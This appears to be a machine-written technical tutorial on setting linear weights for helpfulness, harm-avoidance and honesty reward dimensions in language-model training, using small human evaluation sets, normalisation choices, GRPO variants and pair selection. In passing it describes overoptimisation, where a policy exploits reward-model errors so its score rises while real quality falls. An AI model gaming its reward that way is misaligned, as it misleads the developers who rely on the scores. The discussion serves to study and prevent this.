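# Choosing linear weights for several reward dimensions from a small human evaluation set

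## What reward weights are and where a human evaluation set comes in

Reward weights are the numbers a developer uses to combine several scores for a language model's answer into one. Developers usually want an answer to be helpful, harmless and honest. They can score each quality separately, but the training procedure needs a single number to maximize. A common way to get one is to multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. The weights then determine what the model does when the qualities conflict, for instance when the most useful answer to a question about medication is also the riskiest. Many developers pick the weights by hand, but a small set of human judgments can give them better evidence for the choice.

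### The combined reward

Each separately scored quality is a reward dimension, and a higher score is always better, so the second dimension above is avoidance of harm rather than harm. The score usually comes from a reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, describe the standard build: a pre-trained language model with an extra output that returns one number for a prompt and a response. Its training data are pairs of responses in which a person preferred one, and it learns to give that one the higher number. With three dimensions, the combined reward of a response is

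R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

where the r's are the scores and the w's are the linear weights.

A developer could instead train one reward model on all the preference data, so that training determines the balance between dimensions. Tanwar and Atanasova tried this with small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Of the test items that either a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model got right, the mixed model also got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure is strict because it compares one model with the combined successes of two, but the result is still a reason to keep the dimensions separate. Another reason, given by Williams (2024) in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, is that separate scores let a developer change the balance without retraining the reward models.

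The language model in training is the policy. Its trainer does not maximise R alone, because a policy that does so may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The usual objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty:

average R − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this change. With a small β, the policy can move far from the starting model to increase its reward.

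Optimising a reward score too hard leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising but the quality people care about levels off or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the term only when quality falls. In their simplified model of training, the achievable gain in true quality grows at most with the square root of the smaller of two quantities: the KL budget and, roughly, the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit on that gain by at most about 40%. Weights combine these imperfect scores but cannot correct their errors, and a heavier weight on one dimension makes training optimise harder for that dimension's score, including its errors.

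*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports a case in which training a model to raise its reward scores apparently lowered its quality. One baseline used the equal-weight mean of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score as its reward. Training started from a model already fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, which beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons. After training on the mean, the win rate against the original model was 73.8%. The judge was another language model, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Overoptimisation or a poor balance between the two scores could explain the drop, but the experiment cannot show which.

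### Exchange rates

Suppose response A scores 3 for help, 1 for harm avoidance and 2 for honesty, and response B scores 2, 3 and 2. This is a conflict pair because each response is better than the other on at least one dimension, so which one has the higher weighted total depends on the weights.

| Weights (help, harm avoidance, honesty) | R for A | R for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | B |
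| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | A |

Subtracting B's reward from A's gives w₁ − 2w₂. Honesty drops out because the two responses tie on it, so A wins whenever the help weight is more than twice the harm-avoidance weight. The ratio of the help weight to the harm-avoidance weight is the number of units of harm avoidance that equal one unit of help. In the first row, this ratio is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, so B wins because it has two more units of harm avoidance and only one less of help. In the second row, the ratio is three, so A wins.

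Human judgments help choose among positive weights only on pairs where each response is better on at least one dimension. If one response is at least as good on every dimension and better on some, it gets the higher total under any positive weights. How much of one dimension offsets another also depends on the units each is scored in, and a dimension whose scores spread widely will count for more than its weight suggests.

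Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. Weights of 5, 3 and 2 give A 22 and B 23, so B still wins. In training, the overall size of the weights matters only relative to the KL coefficient β, so multiplying every weight by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out the standard form of the training objective, which has an exact solution. The optimal policy's odds of giving B rather than A equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((R_B − R_A)/β). With the first row's weights and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B by about 2.7. Doubling all the weights, or halving β, raises that multiplier to about 7.4.

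So a developer can make the weights sum to one and use β to set the strength of optimisation, which leaves only two of three weights to choose. A β copied from another project is little use without knowing how large that project's rewards were. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used KL coefficients as high as 500, far above the usual range, because its rewards were large. Some training algorithms, including standard GRPO, divide rewards by their spread within a group of answers, which removes the effect of the rewards' overall size.

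### Three uses of human judgments

Human judgments can bear on the weights in three ways, and each answers a different question.

One way to choose the weights is to ask people for the exchange rate between dimensions. The nearest large-scale example is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Before talking to any model, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important eight attributes of a response were to them. Such ratings are easy to collect, but 90 for safety and 80 for helpfulness does not mean an exchange rate of nine to eight, because the sliders don't measure how much of one attribute people would trade for a given amount of the other. A usable question would be closer to "How much less helpful may an answer be if it is one step safer?"

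The priorities people state may also differ from the ones they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses PRISM to compare the priorities each participant set on sliders with the ratings that person gave to competing responses to the same prompt. The median range of ratings within a conversation was 52 points, so the ratings differ enough to show preferences that can be compared with the slider settings.

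Another use of the human evaluation set is to fit the weights. People see pairs of fixed responses and say which is better overall, without mentioning dimensions, and a statistical procedure estimates the weights that best reproduce their choices. Williams, for example, scored responses on a dozen principles, such as factuality and conciseness, then obtained starting weights by logistic regression on a dataset of human preferences.

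Such a fit usually links rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as the logistic function of the reward difference, 1/(1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))). Adding the same amount to both rewards therefore changes nothing. In the second row of the table the difference is 0.2, so the model predicts that people choose A about 55% of the time. If people choose A far more often than that, the ratios between the weights may still be right but their overall size too small. Aouad and colleagues write the model with a noise scale that divides the difference; at a noise scale of 0.1, the same 0.2 gives 88%. The overall size of fitted weights therefore reflects how consistently people chose, and a developer can discard it before training by rescaling the weights to sum to one.

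The fitted weights reflect how the particular people who judged the evaluation set trade one reward dimension against another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields one score that depends on who judged which pairs and on the model that combined their answers, rather than a neutral "human preference".

The remaining use is to compare trained models. The developer trains one policy for each candidate set of weights and asks people which policy's answers they prefer. The candidates can be coarse. *PoEM* (2026), a study of predicting the results of such training, uses three mixes of helpfulness and harmlessness (50/50, 75/25 and 25/75). Williams had crowdworkers hold conversations in which two models each offered a reply at every step, but he compared training on many dimensions with training on a single score, not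 one weighting with another.

This requires a training run for each candidate set of weights. It is also the only one of the three uses in which people see answers shaped by optimisation. Weights that rank a fixed set of responses well can still produce a bad policy, because training moves the policy towards answers unlike any in that set.

The human evaluation set contains the judgments used for these purposes, and it has to be kept out of reward-model training. Otherwise the reward models would look more accurate on it than they are, and fitting the weights would put extra weight on the dimension whose model had best memorised the answers.

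### From PARADISE to plain averages

Fitting weights to human verdicts is older than language models of the present kind. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, wanted to compare spoken dialogue systems that were good at different things. One of their examples is a pair of train-timetable agents. Agent A checks each city with the caller in a separate question and usually gets it right; agent B folds the check into its next question, which is quicker but leads to more errors in the final result. Their performance formula is

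Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success beyond chance, the c's are costs such as the number of utterances, and N standardises each measure by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression of users' satisfaction ratings on the standardised measures.

Walker and colleagues applied this to invented data for sixteen users. They dropped the count of utterances, which gave almost the same information as the count of repair utterances (those that clear up misunderstandings). The fit then gave a weight of 0.40 for task success and 0.78 for repairs. Agent B scored higher than agent A, 0.44 against −0.44, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the same data, agent A would have scored higher only if the weight on task success had been nearly three times the weight on repairs, but the fitted ratio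 was about one half.

The method was attractive because once the weights existed, nobody had to collect satisfaction ratings again. Walker and colleagues themselves warned that the weights might not carry over to other systems or tasks, and later work supported that warning. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied the method to real users of a system called TOOT, where speech recognition quality, task success and elapsed time mattered most. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a test in which a model fitted on novice users failed to predict the scores of experienced ones.

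A quarter of a century after PARADISE, Google set weights by hand for its dialogue model LaMDA. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, first discard candidate replies whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, then rank the rest by

3·P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and send the top one. The probabilities are the model's own predictions of how crowdworkers would label the reply. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so a drop of 0.1 in the probability of making sense needs a total gain of 0.3 on the other two. The paper's only justification is that this setting worked well for all metrics. The real pull of sensibleness is probably stronger than three to one, because a reply that a crowdworker did not mark as sensible counted automatically as neither specific nor interesting. Safety, meanwhile, has no exchange rate at all: it acts as a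 constraint before the weighing begins. And these weights choose among finished replies. They are not a reward that a policy learns to maximise.

Plain averages are still used, at least for scoring finished models. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) adds a helpfulness score to an honesty score, subtracts a "harmlessness" score in which higher means worse, and divides by three. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) uses the same formula, with helpfulness measured as a win rate and "harmlessness" as the percentage of unsafe answers, so one percentage point of unsafe answers cancels one point of win rate. Neither paper derives this equal weighting from human judgments.

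The paper's results table shows how much a ranking can depend on the weights. When a rival method, H³Fusion, is fine-tuned for helpfulness, it wins 66.5% of comparisons and gives unsafe answers 46% of the time, for an average of 15.8. When it is fine-tuned for honesty, it wins 6.8% and gives unsafe answers 3.2% of the time, for an average of 14.9. The formula therefore ranks the less safe model slightly higher, but raising the weight on unsafe answers by 7% reverses the order.

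## Putting the scores on a common scale

The weights don't show how much each score contributes to the sum unless the scores are on a common scale. If we add two uncorrelated scores with standard deviations of 2.0 and 0.5, giving each a weight of 1, the variance of the sum is 2.0² + 0.5² = 4.25. The first score contributes 94% of that variance and the second 6%.

If both scores are normally distributed, the response that is better on the first score gets the higher total on 84% of conflict pairs, even though the weights are equal. To reduce this to 50%, a developer can give the second score four times the weight of the first, or standardise both scores and keep equal weights. The two methods are equivalent, because w × (r/σ) = (w/σ) × r. PARADISE standardised its measures for the same reason.

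Dimensions with equal spread can still differ in importance, though. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a score difference of 1 predicts that people asked about that dimension alone will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A narrow spread can therefore mean that the responses hardly differ on the dimension, and dividing by a small standard deviation then magnifies differences that people barely notice.

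A developer who fits the weights to human judgments without shrinkage can skip putting the scores on a common scale. The fit compensates for a score with a wider range by giving it a smaller weight, so the ranking is the same in any fixed units. The scale matters when the developer sets the weights by hand, uses equal weights, applies shrinkage or wants to read the weights as priorities.

### Correlation between dimensions

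Standardised scores can still have unequal influence if they are correlated. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, give the covariance between the weighted total and standardised score k as

wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ

where the sum runs over the other dimensions and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between scores j and k. This is a convenient measure of effective weight. Suppose that help and harm avoidance have a correlation of −0.4, harm avoidance and honesty have a correlation of 0.6, and help and honesty are uncorrelated.

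| Dimension | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Harm avoidance | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 0.38 |

Honesty influences the ranking as much as helpfulness does, although its stated weight is less than half as large. Honest responses also tend to avoid harm, so they score well on both dimensions, while helpful responses tend to lose some reward on harm avoidance.

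Correlations like these are common, partly because developers build them in. Olaleye and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure. They set the last three to zero whenever the accuracy reward was not positive. With the correlations they measured across training batches, covariances between rewards made up 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

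Correlation between the reward dimensions changes how often the more honest response wins, but it doesn't change the exchange rate between dimensions for any two particular responses. The effect therefore needs correcting if someone chose the weights as shares of influence, but not if they express exchange rates.

Olaleye and colleagues take a view closer to the second and correct for correlation by whitening. They turn the scores into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one original score, and apply the weights to those. However, a positive weight on a component can result in a negative weight on the original score. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the second reward once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a maths experiment where the correlation was about 0.98, the weight on correct format became −2.01, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

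In tool calling with three or four rewards, their method reached a training reward nearly 4% higher than that of a rival method that normalises each reward separately, but it was no more accurate on held-out tasks. This result is weak support for their method, which can reverse a priority. When two dimensions measure almost the same thing, it is safer to merge them or drop one, as Walker and colleagues did with their count of utterances. Doing so also helps when the evaluation set is small, because correlated scores make fitted weights less certain.

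### Choosing the scale

The simplest method is to standardise over a reference set of responses. The developer samples responses from the starting model, on prompts like those used in training, and computes one standard deviation for each dimension. This takes no human time, so the set can be large. With a thousand independent, normally distributed scores, the standard deviation is accurate to about 2%. The main advantage of this method is that any two dimensions trade off at the same rate on every prompt.

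Some prompts are much more dangerous than others, so harm-avoidance scores may vary mostly between prompts. But people and training algorithms compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose the standard deviation of these scores is 2.0 over the whole set but only 0.5 among responses to the same prompt. Dividing by 2.0 would leave harm avoidance with only a quarter of the influence its weight is meant to give it. Subtracting each prompt's mean from its scores before computing a single standard deviation over the whole set avoids this problem.

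Another method standardises within each prompt, using the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt's responses. Every dimension on which the responses differ then has the same spread on every prompt, which suits a developer who wants no dimension to be overwhelmed by the others on any prompt. But the weight on the raw score becomes wₖ/σₖ(x), where x is the prompt, so the trade-off between raw scores changes from prompt to prompt. If all the responses to a cooking question are harmless, their harm-avoidance scores differ only by noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation gives that noise the same influence as a real difference on another prompt.

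*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) similarly argues, for a single reward, that dividing by the spread of scores within a prompt helps when the scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and diversity of the trained model's responses.

Small groups also make the weights vary at random from prompt to prompt, because a standard deviation computed from four normally distributed scores is typically off by about 40%. With 64 scores, the error is about 9%.

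A third option is to centre each score on the starting model's median for the prompt, so that zero means "as good as a typical response from the starting model". This makes scores easier to interpret, because the zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary and can differ for each prompt. It does not change how a weighted sum ranks the responses to a prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tried centring alone in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* and found no change in the results of training.

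Centring starts to matter when a curve follows it. In 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed replacing each score r with

log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ is here the logistic function and r_ref is the score of a response that counts as good enough. This is the log-sigmoid transformation. Far below the reference, one more unit of score earns almost one unit of reward. At the reference it earns half a unit, and four units above it earns about 0.02. A dimension that is already satisfied therefore almost stops earning reward.

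In their example, people prefer the first response to the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties. They prefer the second 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The sums of the raw scores are equal, so training on them favours neither response. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the transformed scores multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 1.8. The sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on both properties, if the two judgments are independent given the prompt and response.

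Wang and colleagues tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared it with the best raw weighted sum they found using helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9. The transformed sum did better, but on a measure that suited it. A response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both dimensions, which is roughly what the transformation is designed to achieve. A developer whose evaluators would accept a slightly riskier answer for a much more useful one might see a smaller gain, or none.

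The developer still has to choose the reference values for the transformation. Wang and colleagues added the transformed scores without weights, because the reference values do a similar job. If one dimension has a low reference, its reward saturates early and more of the training goes towards improving the other. The best weighting of the raw scores in reinforcement learning had put 0.6 on helpfulness, so they raised the helpfulness reference from the median to the 75th percentile. They estimated these percentiles by sampling 64 responses per prompt and training models to predict the mean and spread of the scores. Developers who use this method should not standardise the scores first, because that changes how far above the reference the reward flattens.

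### What has to stay fixed

On any scale, the weights keep their meaning only while the statistics used to compute it stay fixed. A weighted sum needs a fixed standard deviation for each dimension and a fixed version of each reward model. The log-sigmoid transformation also needs fixed reference values, and whitening needs a fixed correlation matrix. The means in a plain weighted sum can change, because they cancel when the developer compares two responses to the same prompt.

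Suppose the policy learns to be careful, and the standard deviation of harm avoidance falls from 2.0 to 0.5. If the trainer recomputes the standard deviation, the weight on the raw score quadruples, and the policy will give up four times as much helpfulness for the same gain in harm avoidance, even though the evaluators' view of that gain hasn't changed. If the trainer keeps it fixed at 2.0, the trade-off stays as the evaluators set it. Harm avoidance then decides fewer comparisons than before, but only because the responses differ less on it.

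Recomputing the standard deviations also changes the size of the reward relative to the KL coefficient, so training can become more aggressive even if β stays the same. A simple safeguard is to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its dimension's scores once, before training, and give the trainer only the resulting raw weights. With equal weights and the standard deviations from the first example, these would be 0.5 and 2.

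### What GRPO does to the weights

Fixed raw weights may not be enough with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales the rewards itself. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. When there are several dimensions, the weighted scores are usually added first and the total is then normalised.

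Within one prompt, this preserves the exchange rates because the numerator keeps the stated weights and every response in the group has the same denominator, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*. That denominator depends on the variances and covariances of all the weighted scores, so a widely spread dimension can determine most of it. In their example with three rewards, the variance of one accounts for 91% of the total.

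Dividing the reward differences within each prompt by their standard deviation can remove the weights' effect between prompts. If the responses to a prompt differ only in help, the help weight multiplies both the differences and their standard deviation, so it cancels. On such a prompt, a help weight of 0.1 trains the policy as strongly as a weight of 0.9.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how GRPO loses information, using an example with two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. If the total rewards are 0 and 1, the better response scores higher on one dimension, and if they are 0 and 2, it scores higher on both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. With only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026).

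The alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight, adds the results and then normalises across the whole batch. Before that last step, the first case still gives −0.71 and 0.71, but the second gives −1.41 and 1.41, so a response that is better on both dimensions now gets a stronger training signal than one that is better on only one.

A drawback of GDPO is that it discards the size of the differences on each dimension. Suppose one response is better by 0.01 on helpfulness, which has a weight of 0.6, and the other is better by 3 on harm avoidance, which has a weight of 0.4. In a group of two, GDPO makes both differences the same size, so the response that is barely more helpful gets the higher combined score. The dimension with the larger weight determines the result for every conflict pair in a group of two, whatever the scores. Larger groups reduce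 this effect but do not remove it.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO's normalisation to train image-captioning models on continuous scores. Ye, Saveris and colleagues object to GRPO because it cannot distinguish two responses with the same total. This is not a defect for someone who has chosen the exchange rates deliberately, because a weighted sum is supposed to treat such responses as equally good.

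Liu and colleagues tested the methods on tool calling, giving equal weight to a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Correct format, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
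| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO raised accuracy by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 points for the larger one. Without the division, as the third row shows, the smaller model never learned the format. A likely reason is that the correctness reward can vary six times as much as the format reward. Standard GRPO partly hides this imbalance because it enlarges the format differences on prompts where little else varies. Removing the division restores the stated weights, so a developer who removes it has to put the scores on a common scale first.

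GDPO's advantage over GRPO is less clear elsewhere. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other on average at three of four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. GDPO also does not guarantee that the weights will determine the outcome. Liu and colleagues found that an easily earned reward can dominate training almost regardless of its weight.

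A speech experiment isolates the effect of spread more directly. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-speech models on three rewards: similarity to the target speaker, intelligibility and perceived audio quality. Their method divides each reward by its standard deviation over the current batch before weighting it. When they left this step out, perceived quality improved much faster, and speaker similarity more slowly, than when they trained on only one reward per prompt. This is consistent with the standard deviations, which were smaller for similarity than for perceived quality.

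After dividing each reward by its standard deviation, the team found that raising the quality weight from 0.2 to 1.0 sped up gains in quality and slowed gains in similarity. They chose a weight of 0.4 for quality and 1 for each of the other rewards. Because the method recomputes the standard deviations for every batch, the trade-off between the raw rewards can still change during the run, even with these weights fixed.

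### Changing the weights during training

Some methods change the weights on purpose. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) base *SAW* on the observation that a policy learns some dimensions sooner than others. Once nearly every response scores well on a dimension, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and GDPO's separate normalisation magnifies them. In one of their examples, fluctuations of ±0.05 become advantages of ±1.41, about as large as the real signal on the other dimension.

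To fix this, they weight each dimension by its coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean over the batch. Dimensions with varied scores therefore get more weight than those with uniformly high scores. They tested this on tool calling with a newer version of the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, so the accuracies in the two studies are not comparable.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B |
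|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.6% | 36.3% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.5% | 36.4% |
| GDPO | 33.8% | 35.6% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.0% | 36.6% |

All the gains are about one point or less. GDPO alone did worse than GRPO on the larger model, whereas Liu et al. found the opposite. He et al. averaged four evaluation runs, which does not show how much the results would vary if they trained the models again. On a summarisation task, SAW raised the total score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. The language model that judged these summaries also supplied the training rewards, so the test could not reveal overoptimisation of its scores.

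A developer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed weights, and He and colleagues present the fixed weights as the way to set priorities. The product still changes during training. If people have judged how much help a unit of harm avoidance is worth, SAW will lower that amount as the policy becomes safer, because the scores vary less and not because people value safety less. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a related method with an adjustable exponent. Setting the exponent to zero turns the adjustment off and gives GDPO.

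The coefficient of variation also depends on where a score's zero is set. Adding 9 to every score on a dimension with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 changes no ranking, but it cuts the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.05. He et al. handle this by measuring each score from its lowest possible value. That works for rewards with known limits, such as their format check, but scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no lowest value and an arbitrary zero. For such scores, the weights would partly depend on the developer's choice of offset.

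## Collecting the human judgments

Once the scores have a fixed scale, the developer has to decide which responses people will compare and what to ask about them. With only a few hundred judgments, the choice of pairs matters a great deal, because many pairs give no information about how to weight one reward dimension against another.

### Which pairs carry information

Write d for the list of score differences between responses A and B, one for each dimension. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers A with probability p = σ(w·d), where σ is the logistic function and w·d is the weighted sum of the differences. If y is 1 when the person chooses A and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood of the judgment is

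y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Differentiating this twice with respect to the weights gives −p(1 − p)ddᵀ. With the sign reversed, this is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the weights move away from their best-fitting values. More information means a smaller error in the fitted weights. If the weights move along a direction u (a vector of length one), the information from one pair is

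p(1 − p)(u·d)²

Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes the balance between them, so u = (1, −1)/√2. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 1.

| Score differences, A minus B | p | p(1 − p) | (u·d)² | Information about the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 50% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| +1, +1 | 88% | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, 0 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| +2, −2 | 50% | 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 |
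| +6, −1 | 99% | 0.007 | 24.5 | 0.16 |

The pair with differences (+1, +1) gives no information about the relative weights, because shifting weight from one dimension to the other changes neither w·d nor the predicted choice. It helps only to estimate the overall size of the weights. The conflict pair (+1, −1) gives 0.5 units of information about the relative weights, and a conflict twice as large gives four times as much. A lopsided conflict such as (+6, −1) gives little, because nearly everyone picks A.

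The pair (+1, 0) gives a little information about the weights even though it is not a conflict. People pick the better response more often when the weight on that dimension is larger, so comparing this rate between dimensions lets us estimate the ratio of their weights. That estimate depends entirely on the logistic model describing people's mistakes correctly, whereas a conflict pair tests the trade-off directly.

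*Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the same formula to reward models and extends it to many weights. The developer adds up the matrices p(1 − p)ddᵀ for a candidate set of pairs. A D-optimal set maximises the determinant of the sum of these matrices, which shrinks the joint uncertainty about all the weights. An A-optimal set minimises the total variance of the weights.

A dimension on which the responses never differ contributes nothing to these totals. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues had this problem in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), where they turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored items. Many of the behaviours rarely or never arose in their experiments, so they fitted weights for only 89 items and generated candidate responses that varied on the behaviours they wanted to study.

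### Picking conflict pairs from a pool

The developer can also draw the pairs from the responses sampled to standardise the scores. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs. The developer computes the score differences, keeps the pairs whose differences have opposite signs, and ranks them by the information formula, using equal weights as a provisional guess. Taking only one or two pairs from each prompt keeps the set varied.

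Conflicts are usually easy to find. If the score differences on two dimensions are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of pairs that conflict is arccos(ρ)/π. This is half of all pairs when the scores are uncorrelated, 63% when the correlation is −0.4 and 30% when it is 0.6.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) describes a way to select the whole set before anyone labels a pair. This is difficult because p depends on the weights the developer is trying to find. Some designs avoid the problem by dropping the factor p(1 − p), but *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the result may not be optimal. In the table above, such a design would score the (+6, −1) pair twelve times as high as the (+1, −1) pair, although the (+6, −1) pair carries only a third as much information.

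A more robust approach is to use pairs with different switching points, where the switching point is the exchange rate between the two dimensions at which people's preference would flip. It is 2 for a pair with differences of (+1, −2), because the two options are equally good when one point on the first dimension is worth two on the second. A set with switching points at 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 and 3 will include some close calls for any true rate in that range.

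Some pairs, however, show a large conflict only because a reward model has made a mistake, so choosing the pairs with the largest conflicts also selects for these mistakes. Someone should read a sample of the chosen pairs and check that each response really is better on the dimension where it scores higher.

A set made only of conflicts also doesn't represent ordinary use, so it can't show how often the language model gives harmful answers or how often the combined reward agrees with people on everyday prompts. Selecting conflicts doesn't bias the fitted weights if the linear model is correct, because the selection depends on the scores and not on people's answers. But if the linear model is only roughly right, the weights will suit the selected conflicts and may be wrong for other cases.

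There is evidence that weights shift with context. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare plans for repairing damage that an AI agent had caused. Good communication influenced their choices more in scenarios about mental health support than in scenarios about social media. A developer can deal with this by spreading the conflict pairs across topics and checking the result on a separate random sample of ordinary prompts.

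An existing preference dataset may lack examples on which the objectives conflict, because someone has removed them. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe several curation methods that keep or construct only examples on which the objectives agree. Such data may be useful for training, but it provides almost no information about how much of one objective people would trade for another.

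### What to ask people

The simplest question to ask people is which response is better overall. It resembles the choice users make, and people can answer it without knowing how they weigh one quality against another. But each answer carries little information and doesn't include a reason for the choice.

Asking raters to score each dimension as well lets the developer check the reward models. Li and colleagues had 230 raters score the plans in 1,130 pairs from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, including speed, focus and avoidance of side harms, and then choose the better plan in each pair. A logistic regression of the choices on the scores indicated that people favoured fast, tightly targeted plans over thorough or long-lasting ones.

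Scores for each dimension don't show how much of one dimension people would trade for another, so the developer also needs their overall choices between responses. Someone who gives both may adjust the scores to justify the choice, which would make the fit look better than it is. Having different people do the two tasks avoids this. Weights fitted to human scores are specific to those scores, so the developer has to refit or convert them before using them with reward models.

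Direct trade-off questions come from decision analysis, where the standard technique is swing weighting. *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes the steps. A person imagines an option that is bad on every dimension and chooses the dimension they would improve first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the person rates the improvement on each other dimension relative to it.

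Suppose a rater gives 100 points to harm avoidance, 60 to help and 40 to honesty, and the scores on these dimensions have ranges of 5, 2 and 4 units. Dividing points by range gives 20, 30 and 10 points per unit, or weights of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17 when rescaled to sum to 1. Help gets the largest weight, even though the rater cared most about the swing in harm avoidance, because one unit covers half the range of help.

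Pairwise importance judgments leave out this step. In the analytic hierarchy process, people state how strongly they favour one objective over another, and *Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) notes that the method doesn't use values from the actual alternatives. As with the PRISM sliders, we therefore don't know what range of scores each person had in mind.

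*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) criticizes swing weighting for asking about unnatural extremes, with every attribute but one in its worst state. For a language model, that might be an answer that is perfectly honest but useless and dangerous. The paper proposes asking people to compare more realistic options and letting them answer with a range. Each answer rules out some weights, which leaves a set of acceptable weights instead of a single estimate.

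Another solution is to ask about smaller swings. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) uses the improvement from average to the top 10%. A developer could similarly show raters a median response and a 90th-percentile response on each dimension. *Value of agreement in decision analysis* (2020) describes how several people can make their numbers comparable by first agreeing on one reference dimension and giving it a fixed number of points.

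These methods suit a few people who have time for the task. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) interviewed 11 stakeholders individually and tested whether each accepted the conditions for adding the dimensions together. For a language model, a simple version of this test is to ask how much helpfulness a person would give up for safer advice, first when both answers are honest and then when both contain a false claim. If the amount changes, no fixed set of weights can describe that person's view.

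For most developers, overall preferences on conflict pairs should be the main evidence, because they are choices between real responses. Swing weights are a useful check and can also serve as the values that a later fit shrinks towards.

### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

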